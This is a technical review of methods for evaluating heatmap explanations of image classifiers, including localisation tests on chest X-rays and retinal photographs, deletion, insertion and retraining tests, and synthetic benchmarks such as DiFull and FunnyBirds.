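| PatchNet, 11-pixel patches | 52.4% | 50.4% | 0.515 |
| CAM | 28.9% | 89.1% | 0.452 |
| Grad-CAM | 32.2% | 78.2% | 0.473 |

Tossing a coin for every pixel would give an exact match of 50%, a recall of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. The paper concludes that PatchNet's features are related to DNA condensation because all three of its scores are higher than this. However, PatchNet highlighted 50.4% of the stained pixels, and if the stain covers less than a fifth of the image, the exact match implies that it also highlighted about 47% of the unstained ones. With 354 nuclei, this small a difference might still be statistically detectable, but the paper gives no confidence interval. CAM and Grad-CAM have AUROCs slightly below chance, so PatchNet's map is the best of the three, but any relation between these maps and the stain is very weak.

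Radhakrishnan and colleagues left out precision because a map could achieve high precision only if CENP-A marked every feature that matters for the classification, and it does not. Exact match and AUROC have the same problem, since both also penalise a map for highlighting other useful features. A heatmap can therefore score near chance and still represent the network accurately, because the network may rely on something other than condensed DNA.

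### MedicalPatchNet on chest X-rays

CheXlocalize is a collection of chest X-rays in which radiologists outlined ten findings pixel by pixel. Saporta, Gui and colleagues used it in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) and found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind radiologists on small findings with complex shapes. Wienholt and colleagues used the 668 test X-rays in CheXlocalize to compare MedicalPatchNet's heatmaps with post hoc maps from their whole-image network. Neither model had trained on outlines.

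The table gives hit rates for five of the findings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for two of the methods. "Raw" is MedicalPatchNet's map of patch logits, and "scaled" is the version multiplied by the image's probability.

| Finding | X-rays with it, about | Raw | Scaled | Grad-CAM | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 10 | 0.794 (0.500–1.000) | 0.498 | 0.195 (0.000–0.500) | 1.000 |
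| Lung lesion | 14 | 0.564 (0.267–0.824) | 0.281 | 0.216 (0.000–0.444) | 0.850 |
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 0.269 (0.206–0.339) | 0.464 | 0.376 (0.305–0.446) | 0.972 |
| Lung opacity | 310 | 0.395 (0.339–0.451) | 0.493 | 0.424 (0.369–0.481) | 0.559 |
| Support devices | 315 | 0.668 (0.614–0.717) | 0.409 | 0.272 (0.223–0.316) | 0.933 |
| Mean of all ten findings | | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw map's lead over Grad-CAM depends heavily on two rare findings, pneumothorax and lung lesions. On the other eight, the raw map's mean hit rate is 0.437 and Grad-CAM's is 0.418. Grad-CAM has the higher hit rate on six of all ten findings. The scaled map does better, with a mean of 0.491 on the same eight findings and a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM on nine of the ten. But scaling alone should not change the hit rate, so a lead of a few hundredths means little until someone explains why the raw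 and scaled maps differ.

Even the radiologist scored only 0.559 on lung opacity and 0.510 on consolidation, where fluid or tissue fills the air spaces. Experts disagree about where these findings are, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. The gap for an enlarged heart has another likely cause. Wienholt and colleagues note that people outline the whole heart, while heatmaps typically highlight only the edges that best distinguish it from a normal one.

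Larger findings are easier to hit. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, Wienholt and colleagues report a hit rate of 0.746 when the outline is larger than the median and 0.364 otherwise. Chance explains part of this difference, since a randomly placed point also hits large regions more often.

### How the choice of cases reverses the ranking

Wienholt and colleagues also turned each map into a mask, using one threshold per finding that they tuned on separate X-rays. They averaged the IoU in two ways:

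| Cases included | Scaled | Raw | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives only | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| True positives, false positives and false negatives | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.054 |

In a true positive, the X-ray has the finding and the mask is not empty. A false positive has a mask but no finding, and a false negative has a finding but an empty mask. The IoU is zero in both kinds of error, so for each finding

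$$\text{IoU}_{\text{all}} = \text{IoU}_{\text{TP}} \times \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of cases. Dividing one published average by the other therefore gives the share of true positives. For pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, this share is 0.031/0.174, or 18%, for Grad-CAM. About 18% of the test X-rays have the finding, so Grad-CAM must have highlighted something in practically every X-ray, with or without fluid. For MedicalPatchNet's scaled map, the share is 0.109/0.221, or 49%, which means that the mask was empty for more than three quarters of the X-rays without fluid.

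The same calculation shows that Grad-CAM highlighted something in practically every X-ray for all ten findings. MedicalPatchNet did so for only four: lung opacity, atelectasis, enlarged heart and enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest). On these four, Grad-CAM leads whichever cases are included, and the raw and scaled maps have almost identical IoUs, as they would if their masks filled the whole image. MedicalPatchNet's lead when all cases are included comes from the other six findings, where its masks were often empty when the finding was absent.

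The average over all cases thus reflects both how well a method outlines a finding and how well it leaves the map blank when there is none. Wienholt and colleagues consider this average more relevant for clinical use, because maps that highlight healthy tissue lower it. But software could also hide the Grad-CAM map whenever the classifier's probability is below its decision threshold. This would probably remove much of MedicalPatchNet's lead, because the whole-image network classifies these findings about as well.

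### Lesions in retinal photographs

Djoumessi and colleagues tested their retinal hybrid on 81 photographs with outlined lesions. They divided each heatmap into squares 33 pixels wide and measured precision as the share of positive squares that contained a lesion. The sparse version built on BagNet was considerably more precise than the other models, including a plain BagNet and a vision transformer with Grad-CAM. The version built on ResNet-50 did worse, probably because of its larger receptive field. The squares are the same size as BagNet's patches, which may favour the BagNet models.

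In the study by Djoumessi and colleagues, three ophthalmologists marked lesions in 65 photographs. The sparse BagNet reached a precision of 0.941, compared with 0.656 for guided backpropagation, a post hoc gradient-based method, on a ResNet-50. On five external collections, precision ranged from 0.656 to 0.965 for the sparse BagNet and from 0 to 0.336 for guided backpropagation. The zero comes from a collection with 84 photographs of diseased eyes and may be due to a technical fault, since even randomly placed boxes should sometimes hit a lesion. The two methods also ran on different networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the heatmap method. In *Soft-CAM*, however, Djoumessi and Berens report a good localisation result for guided backpropagation, which they attribute to its high-resolution maps.

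### Why a false map can score better

Wienholt and colleagues warn against choosing a heatmap method by localisation accuracy alone, and illustrate this with a thought experiment. X-rays often carry a small L or R marking the patient's left or right side. Suppose every X-ray with a fracture has an R and every X-ray without one has an L, and a network learns to classify the images by the letter, ignoring the bones. One heatmap method correctly highlights the letter, while another highlights bones at random. The second method could score higher on localisation accuracy because it sometimes highlights the fracture by chance.

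If a classifier relies on a letter in the image, a map that correctly highlights the letter never hits a fracture, while a map that wrongly highlights the bones sometimes does. AUROC can make the gap look larger. If bones fill 20% of the image and the fracture 1%, a map that highlights all bones evenly has an AUROC of 0.90, while a map that highlights a letter the size of the fracture has 0.49. A radiologist would probably also prefer the bone map, because radiologists look at the bones.

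Something similar can happen in real collections. According to *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), earlier work on a widely used set of brain scans showed that a model can predict tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap concentrated on the tumour could therefore look right but omit evidence the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that a map may overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way researchers prepared it. In MedicalPatchNet, the patches with the strongest average logits form a lung-shaped region in the middle of the X-ray. A single map of that region, used for every patient, would overlap many lung findings.

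Control regions can reveal this kind of overlap. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) checks whether a heatmap overlaps the marked box more than it overlaps shifted, distant and randomly sized boxes. It also compares the maps with radiologists' outlines and measures the effect of covering patches. Every medical vision-language model it examined (a model that processes images together with text) failed at least one of the three tests. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so a heatmap can both agree with experts and be faithful to the model.

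A poor overlap score is harder to interpret when the map may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The values in MedicalPatchNet's basic map are the patch scores that the model combines into its decision, so bright patches outside the radiologist's outline did count as evidence for the class. The model may be using a shortcut, or a real sign of disease that the radiologist did not outline. With Grad-CAM, the map itself could also be wrong. A high score does not rule out any of these problems with certainty, because an unfaithful map may still agree with the expert.

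### Maps in the hands of clinicians

Localisation accuracy still matters if doctors use the map to decide where to look. A highlighted spot that contains a lesion gives them something to check, even if the model based its decision on something else. Djoumessi and colleagues tested this use with six ophthalmologists, who judged whether retinal photographs showed diabetic retinopathy. They did one task without help, one with the model's prediction and confidence, and one that also showed up to 12 boxes around the strongest patches. Each task had 60 photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly 75%.

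| Help | Accuracy, all photographs | Accuracy, mild disease | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 |
| Prediction | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
| Prediction and boxes | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. With it, the ophthalmologists were about as accurate as if they had always followed the model. The boxes added 2.8 points over the prediction alone overall and 11.6 points on mild disease, but even the larger gain was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). The time saved was significant, though practice could explain part of it if everyone did the tasks in the order listed.

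The researchers found no effect of the boxes on the ophthalmologists' accuracy when the model was wrong. The boxes can still be informative. Two clinicians examined 30 photographs that the model had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased, and the boxes typically contained real retinopathy-related abnormalities that were too few or too mild for a diagnosis.

Three of the six ophthalmologists were also authors of the study, and three of the authors had marked the lesions used to test precision. The study had no condition with poorly placed boxes. Showing some ophthalmologists random boxes, or boxes from a post hoc map, would test whether the time saving comes from accurate localisation.

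## Testing a heatmap by changing the image

Covering part of an image and running the classifier again shows whether that part affects the class score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduces two tests based on this idea, because a heatmap's overlap with expert markings cannot show why a model made its decision. The tests need only the image, the heatmap and the classifier.

### Deletion and insertion

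The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image (pixels or patches) from the highest heatmap value to the lowest.
2. Replace the top region with a filling, such as plain grey, and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the next region too, and continue until only filling is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of the image replaced, and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

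A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from the filling and adds regions of the real image in the same order, so a large area is good. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) report a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, with the pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients. They interpret this to mean that the model completely stops recognizing the bird after about 27% of the pixels are removed.

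### Why a map of averaged logits passes

For a model that averages the logits of non-overlapping patches, we can work out the result of the deletion test in advance. If patch $i$ has the logit $s_i$ and the filling has the logit $r$, replacing the patch changes the image's logit $S$ by $(r - s_i)/n$, by the independence property. After several replacements, with $K$ as the set of replaced patches, the logit is

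$$S_K = S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in K}(r - s_i)$$

For any number of replacements, $S_K$ is lowest when $K$ contains the patches with the highest scores. Replacing patches in the map's order, from the highest score down, therefore makes $S_K$ as low as possible at every step. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the probability is also as low as possible. The table shows an image of four patches with logits 6, 2, −1 and −3 and a filling that scores 0.

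| Patches replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, highest first | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Probability, lowest first | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

None of the 24 possible orders has a smaller area than 0.40. More generally, Hama and colleagues prove that ranking the inputs by the change each one causes gives the best possible score for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression.

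MedicalPatchNet's basic map would therefore pass this test even if the network had learned nothing, because the argument also holds for random weights. No other map of the same model can do better on the test. The test can still reveal a programming error, such as a map drawn upside down.

The guarantee holds only if the filling scores the same everywhere, and blur does not. If blurring lowers one patch's score from 5 to 4 and another's from 3 to −1, the total falls by 1 for the first patch and by 4 for the second, even though the second started with the lower score. BagNet's patches also overlap, so covering a region changes several scores at once. BagNet uses softmax, so a patch with high logits for every class can rank first on the tench map even though removing it hardly changes the probability of "tench".

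When parts of the image interact, the best ranking for deletion may differ from the best ranking for insertion. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog 4 points if at least one eye is visible and 3 points if a collar is visible. For deletion, the best order removes the collar first and then the eyes, so the score goes from 7 to 4, 4 and 0. Removing an eye first would leave the score at 7 because the other eye is still visible. For insertion, the best order adds one eye, then the collar, then the other eye, so the score goes from 0 to 4, 7 and 7.

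### What to put in place of a region

The filling itself may contain evidence that affects the classifier's score. If the filling in the four-patch example scored 3 instead of 0, the deletion area would rise from 0.40 to 0.71 with the same model and map, and an image made only of filling would get a probability of 0.95. Scoring a single patch of filling is enough to check for this in a patch model, but in a whole-image network the filling's effect also depends on what surrounds it.

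Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can classify an oval region pasted onto plain grey as a balloon. For deletion, they fill the removed pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 heatmap methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the test with different fillings for the deleted pixels, such as noise, single colours and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the filling.

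They show that the problem exists even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value are optimal. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on $x_i$, and they prove that the optimal maps then use the gradient alone. For example, zeroing a pixel with weight 1 and value 5 changes the output more than zeroing a pixel with weight 2 and value 1, but adding noise has a larger effect on the second pixel.

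Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues do not consider it more reliable. About 80% of the insertion score came from images whose representations inside the network were far from those of the training images. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the originals. Methods may therefore agree on insertion mainly because the test gives high scores to whichever regions first make a strange image look normal.

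None of the usual fillings both removed the evidence and kept the image similar to those the network was trained on. The network often predicted a class with confidence even when the image was entirely filling. Picard and colleagues generate a filling for each network by searching for an image that brings the inputs of its last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between the two goals, though they acknowledge that the search may not find the best image.

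Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. This keeps the image realistic but can restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap highlights the snow and the test removes it, but the inpainting model paints new snow. The class score stays high, so the correct heatmap fails the test.

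A map's sharpness also affects its scores on these tests. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that mark a few important regions precisely, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information to the empty image. As the paper's own maps became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A patch map could therefore beat a Grad-CAM map on deletion and lose on insertion, and neither result would show which map is more faithful.

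*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to draw heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. A good score on those tests then mainly shows that the training worked, and the network may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the filling. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that such measures are too sensitive to arbitrary choices to rank heatmap methods reliably. It also notes that several methods beat a random map in carefully controlled comparisons on ordinary object classification. Telling a useful map from a random one therefore seems a more realistic goal than ranking the good ones.

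### HiT with zeros and with blur

The Hindered Transformer (HiT) is a more interesting case for these tests than MedicalPatchNet. Its map adds up to the logit, but its attention weights depend on the whole image, so its own ranking is not guaranteed to be the best. Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's map with two post hoc maps of the same network, one from its mean attention weights and one from Grad-CAM. These are the results on ImageNet for the version without token pooling:

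| Map | Insertion, zeros | Insertion, blur | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT's own map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Mean attention | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

HiT's map scores much better than the other two in every comparison. Its deletion area doubles when regions are blurred instead of set to zero, probably because a blurred region still contains some of the evidence. On insertion, mean attention scores better than Grad-CAM with zeros but slightly worse with blur, and the same reversal occurs on the bird, car and dog photographs.

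When HiT uses token pooling, which makes its maps coarser, whether it leads can depend on what fills the missing pixels. On photographs of pets, HiT had an insertion score of 0.67 and Grad-CAM 0.64 when the pixels were filled with zeros, but both scored 0.60 when they were filled with blur.

Some of the curves reverse direction near the end. In the version without pooling, the probability falls as the last regions are added and rises as the last ones are removed, because these regions count against the class. In the four-patch example, the probability likewise rises from 0.27 to 0.50 once the patches with negative logits are replaced.

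Comparing different models requires another correction. Suppose one model's deletion curve falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0 and another's from 0.5 to 0. The areas are 0.45 and 0.25, so the second model scores better, but only because it was less confident before anything was deleted. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each model's average curve to run from 0 to 1 before computing the area, which gives 0.5 for both. By this measure, HiT did better than B-cos, than an ordinary transformer with post hoc maps, and than the other interpretable transformers they tested.

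Stretching cannot correct for the curvature of the sigmoid or softmax. For a yes-or-no model, halving a logit of 6 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, while halving a logit of 2 lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73. A confident model's curve therefore stays high for longer than a less confident model's, even if their evidence is spread over the image in the same way. Recording the logit instead of the probability would avoid this.

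Jeanneret and colleagues also added a little random noise to the maps before ranking the regions, because their sorting procedure otherwise tended to take regions with equal values from the top left corner first. This matters for any map with large uniform areas, including the sparse retinal maps, where most values are close to zero.

### Retraining after removal

A drop in the class score after deletion can mean that the region mattered or that the damage itself disrupted the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two. ROAR computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the removed pixels contained the useful information,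 the new network should be less accurate.

An experiment with random pixels shows why retraining is needed. A ResNet-50 trained on normal ImageNet photographs was right 76.7% of the time on undamaged photographs, but only 0.5% of the time after 90% of the pixels in each, chosen at random, were replaced. A network trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

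In their main experiment, Hooker and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. Averaging the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image did much better than random, and so did computing the variance of those gradients.

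Retraining tests something somewhat different from deletion, because the new network need not rely on the same evidence as the old one. BagNet recognises a tench partly by the fingers that hold it. If a heatmap correctly highlights the fingers and the test removes them from every photograph, a new network can learn to recognise the fish itself and be just as accurate, which would make the map look wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant evidence. They test several degrees of removal, hoping that accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

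ROAR also tends to reward blurring, which directly affects comparisons of sharpness. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished heatmaps without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases.

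The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds, one of scattered pixels and one of a single rectangle, and retrained the network each time:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of removal uses any knowledge of the model, but the rectangle scores far better on ROAR because it can remove a whole bird, whereas a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels. Across the methods Song and colleagues tested, differences in the total variation of the removed regions accounted for 82 to 95% of the differences in accuracy. A blurry CAM map could therefore score better than a finely detailed patch map because it removes larger connected areas. Song and colleagues recommend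 reporting total variation next to the ROAR score. A random baseline with regions of similar shape would also help.

### Masking patches singly and together

Brendel and Bethge's test of additivity, in which they covered spaced squares one at a time and then all together, examines the network rather than a heatmap. If $S(x)$ is the class logit for image $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the change that covers square $i$, the test compares the two sides of

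$$S(x) - S\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(S(x) - S(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

The left side is the effect of covering all the squares at once, and the right side is the sum of the effects of covering each square separately. The squares make up about a quarter of the image. For a BagNet, the two sides are equal whatever the squares are filled with, as long as no patch contains parts of two squares.

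For other networks, Brendel and Bethge report only how well the sum of the separate changes correlates with the effect of covering all the squares together. The correlation is strong for VGG-16 with squares wider than about 30 pixels, and weaker for deeper networks. But a high correlation doesn't show that the two are equal. If covering all the squares together always had twice the effect of the separate changes added up, the correlation would be 1, but the sum would be only half the true effect for every image. Redundant evidence, like the two eyes of a dog, could cause such an error.

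The result suggests that, for VGG-16, a map of the effects of covering single squares should rank images fairly well by how much the class score drops when several distant squares are covered together, at least for squares of this size. Such a map leaves out more of what ResNet-152 does, because the effect of one region depends more on the others. Even a perfectly additive network may draw its evidence from different places than a BagNet does, so additivity alone does not justify using BagNet's map to explain it.

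### BagNet's maps on other networks

Brendel and Bethge tested that use separately. They ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels using BagNet's heatmap, covered the top 100, about 13% of the image, and measured the probability that each of four other networks still assigned to its leading class. For comparison, they also ranked the squares using post hoc maps computed on the tested network itself, including maps from DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. A lower probability means that the map located more of the evidence the network relied on.

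| Tested network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet, 9 pixels | BagNet, 17 pixels | BagNet, 33 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet with 17-pixel patches did best on all four networks, although its maps come from a different model. Its lead over DeepLIFT was small on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 the probability fell to 0.263 with BagNet's map and only to 0.379 with DeepLIFT's. Comparisons are safest within a row, because the networks may have started with different levels of confidence.

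Brendel and Bethge conclude that the image parts relevant to BagNets are similarly relevant to ordinary networks. The experiment supports this as far as where the evidence is located. It does not show that the networks use the same features there, since covering a dog's head removes both the texture of its fur and the shape of its face. It also does not show that they combine the evidence in the same way. A hand-drawn outline of the object might also transfer well, and comparing BagNet's map with such an outline would show how much the map adds.

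The differences between the BagNets are also evidence against treating transfer as a measure of similarity between models. BagNet's logits correlate with those of VGG-16 at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. If transfer depended mainly on how closely two models agree, the 33-pixel version should have the best map for VGG-16, but it has the worst of the three, probably because its larger patches locate the evidence less precisely.

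The shape of the covered area may have helped BagNet, as it does in ROAR. Neighbouring 33-pixel patches share most of their content, so their top-ranked squares tend to lie together and cover whole parts of an object, while those of gradient-based maps are often scattered. Shape probably does not fully explain the result, because the 9-pixel patches are hardly larger than the covered squares and their maps still beat DeepLIFT on every network.

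The experiment is stronger evidence against the post hoc maps than it is for using BagNet to explain other networks. DeepLIFT had full access to ResNet-50 and still missed squares whose removal would have lowered the probability further. BagNet's map can suggest regions that might matter to a particular network, but they still need to be tested by covering them in the image and running that network again.

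### Removing regions from retinal photographs

Djoumessi and colleagues compared the BagNet and ResNet-50 versions of their retinal hybrid by removing patches from test photographs that the models had classified correctly. They removed the highest-ranked patches step by step and measured how far the confidence in the class fell.

For diabetic retinopathy, the sparse BagNet version did best, the version built on ResNet second worst, and the standard vision transformer worst. For macular degeneration, the sparse ResNet version beat the sparse BagNet version. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that a network with a larger receptive field suits the larger lesions of macular degeneration, and note that ResNet also classified this disease well.

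The explanation is plausible, but each map was tested on its own network, so the result depends on both the map and the classifier. A network that spreads its evidence over a large lesion keeps some confidence when a few patches are removed, even if its map is perfectly accurate. Differences in calibration could also affect the result. Testing several maps on each network, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with HiT, would show whether the ResNet version has the better map for macular degeneration or only a classifier whose confidence falls faster.

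## Testing a heatmap where the right answer is known

Deletion tests and expert outlines both leave some doubt about what the network used. Researchers can reduce this doubt by building the images or the network so that they know in advance which regions can affect the class score.

### Grids of photographs

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele used a test of this kind in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). They joined photographs of different classes into a grid of $n$ by $n$ cells and computed the heatmap for one of the classes, which should fall on the cell that contains it. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the map at pixel $p$, the score for cell $x_i$ is

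$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p\in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A map with all its positive values in the right cell scores 1, and a map with its positive values spread evenly over an n by n grid scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 on a 2 by 2 grid.

The test, now called the grid pointing game, needs no object outlines, but it assumes that the other cells contain no evidence for the class. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tried to ensure this by using only ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They still found a grid with two breeds of dog in which features of one dog raised the logit for the other's breed. Suppose the correct dog's cell adds 6 to the logit for its breed and the other dog's fur adds 2 to the same logit. A map that shows both contributions scores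 0.75, while a map that omits the fur scores 1, even though it is less faithful to the network.

### Disconnecting the other cells

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao and colleagues, 2022) solved this problem with a stricter test called DiFull. Each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own copy of the final classifier. The logit for the top left cell therefore depends only on that cell, so any heat elsewhere is an error. The bottom right cell contains a second photograph of the same class as the top left one, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

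Grad-CAM fails this test. On VGG19, its maps for the top left cell highlight the bottom right cell as well. The cause is the averaging of gradients. Suppose one channel has the value 8 in both cells that show the class and 0 in the other two. The gradient is 1 in the connected cell and 0 in the three disconnected ones, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average:

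| Cell | Channel value | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (connected) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (same class) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grad-CAM map scores 0.5. Multiplying gradient and value separately at each position gives a score of 1.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method for each test. Methods based on plain gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, were nearly perfect on DiFull because the gradient is zero at disconnected pixels. Covering one small square at a time also worked well. *RISE*, which covers the image with random masks and was published with the deletion test, did poorly. A disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it shares a mask with pixels that matter, and 1,000 masks were too few to average this out.

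The ranking was different in the ordinary grid game. Integrated Gradients did poorly when it traced the logit back to the pixels, with positive values nearly as common outside the right cell as inside it. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the network's last grid, where Grad-CAM normally works, it did about as well as Grad-CAM. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the last steps of the network.

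Blurring also raised the score. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide scored higher than Grad-CAM, even though the blurred map still traced the logit back to the pixels. Each cell is 224 pixels wide, so the test cannot detect the loss of fine detail. The score therefore does not reflect a patch map's main advantage over a coarse map, its precision within an object.

Tests that use only the brightest pixel can favour coarse maps for a different reason. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines the Quantus software's version of the pointing game, which counts a hit if any pixel tied for the maximum lies on the object. Maps that give one value to a whole segment have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels. Picking one tied pixel at random removed most of the advantage of two segment-based methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. MedicalPatchNet's basic map would benefit from ties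 in the same way, because all 4,096 pixels in its brightest tile have the same value.

DiFull cannot show whether a map is right within the connected cell, because a map that fills this cell evenly gets a perfect score without locating the evidence. Rao and colleagues therefore describe passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

### Networks that cannot use part of the image

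In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a similar test with a single network and ordinary-sized images. They trained a version of VGG-16 whose last grid has 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the classifier. The remaining cells have receptive fields that reach further down, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

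They made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable band. One set joins pieces of two photographs, and the other consists of generated pictures of two animals stacked on top of each other. For each heatmap $\Lambda$, they measured

$$\mu = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{unused}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives the average of $100\mu$ for eight relatives of CAM, which differ mainly in how they weight the channels.

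| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the share of a map's squared values that lies in the unused band, so it is not a percentage of the heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, because the band covers 24% of the map, and Eigen-CAM does no better than that. A Grad-CAM map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared values in the band, which is far less than 24%, but the correct amount is zero.

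HiResCAM multiplies gradient and value at each position, so it gives zero wherever the weights are zero. But its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, even though only the bottom 24% has no influence. Evidence from the 37% in between reaches the classifier through cells higher up, so HiResCAM shows it there. The method is exact for the cells of the last grid, but its pixel maps are wrong because those cells also respond to pixels outside their own area.

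Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in the unused part of a small network with random weights. This proof is weaker evidence than the experiment, which shows that the error persists in a trained network that classifies well. With random weights, the sum inside Grad-CAM is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the ReLU keeps only positive values, so the average must be above zero wherever the channels are active.

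### Birds with removable parts

Synthetic images allow finer tests than a grid does. *FunnyBirds* (2023) provides 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. Every bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the dataset records which pixels belong to each part. One can generate the same bird without its beak, measure how far the class score falls, and compare the drop with the heat on the beak. This removes the beak without covering it with a grey square, and the beakless bird does not match any other species, because every species has all five parts.

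Knowing how the images were made is not enough to know exactly what a trained network uses. If both the beak and the tail identify a species, a network can ignore one of them and still be right. Even in the white-square experiment, where only the square distinguishes the classes, a network could in principle rely on just one corner of the square. We therefore still need to remove the parts from the image and measure the effect on that network.

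### BagNet as a reference

Brendel and Bethge propose testing post hoc methods on BagNets, whose true patch contributions are available for any photograph. For example, one could compute a Grad-CAM map of a BagNet and compare it with the BagNet's own map. This test doesn't require artificial images or disconnected cells.

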